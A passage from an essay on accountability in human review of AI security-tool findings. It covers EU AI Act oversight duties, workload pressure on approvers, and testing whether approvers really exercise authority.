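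The objection is sound where the approver can't realistically refuse, and the law gives her little help. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention time and won't apply to most security tools. The Cyber Resilience Act and PCI DSS at least put their duties on the company, so the shop can't escape them by blaming an engineer, though it could still discipline or dismiss her.

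Leaving out the name would not give her more time, though, and would make it harder to discover that she had too little. The kernel's rule works better because contributors can hold back a patch they don't understand, while an engineer with a queue and a release date may not have that choice.

Each decision should therefore be recorded under the name of the person who controls it. The engineer can answer for a finding she had time to examine. The manager who assigned her 60 findings a day should answer for the ones she had to rush, and should sign any rule that lets the filter close findings automatically. The record supports this division because it includes the number of findings waiting.

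A company can test whether its approvers have real authority by checking how often they have delayed a release and what happened next. If an approver has accepted a thousand findings and fixes in a row, the tool may be very good, or she may have learned that refusing is pointless. Giving her a planted finding with a verdict known to be wrong would help show which explanation is right, provided the company does not punish her for holding up the release.
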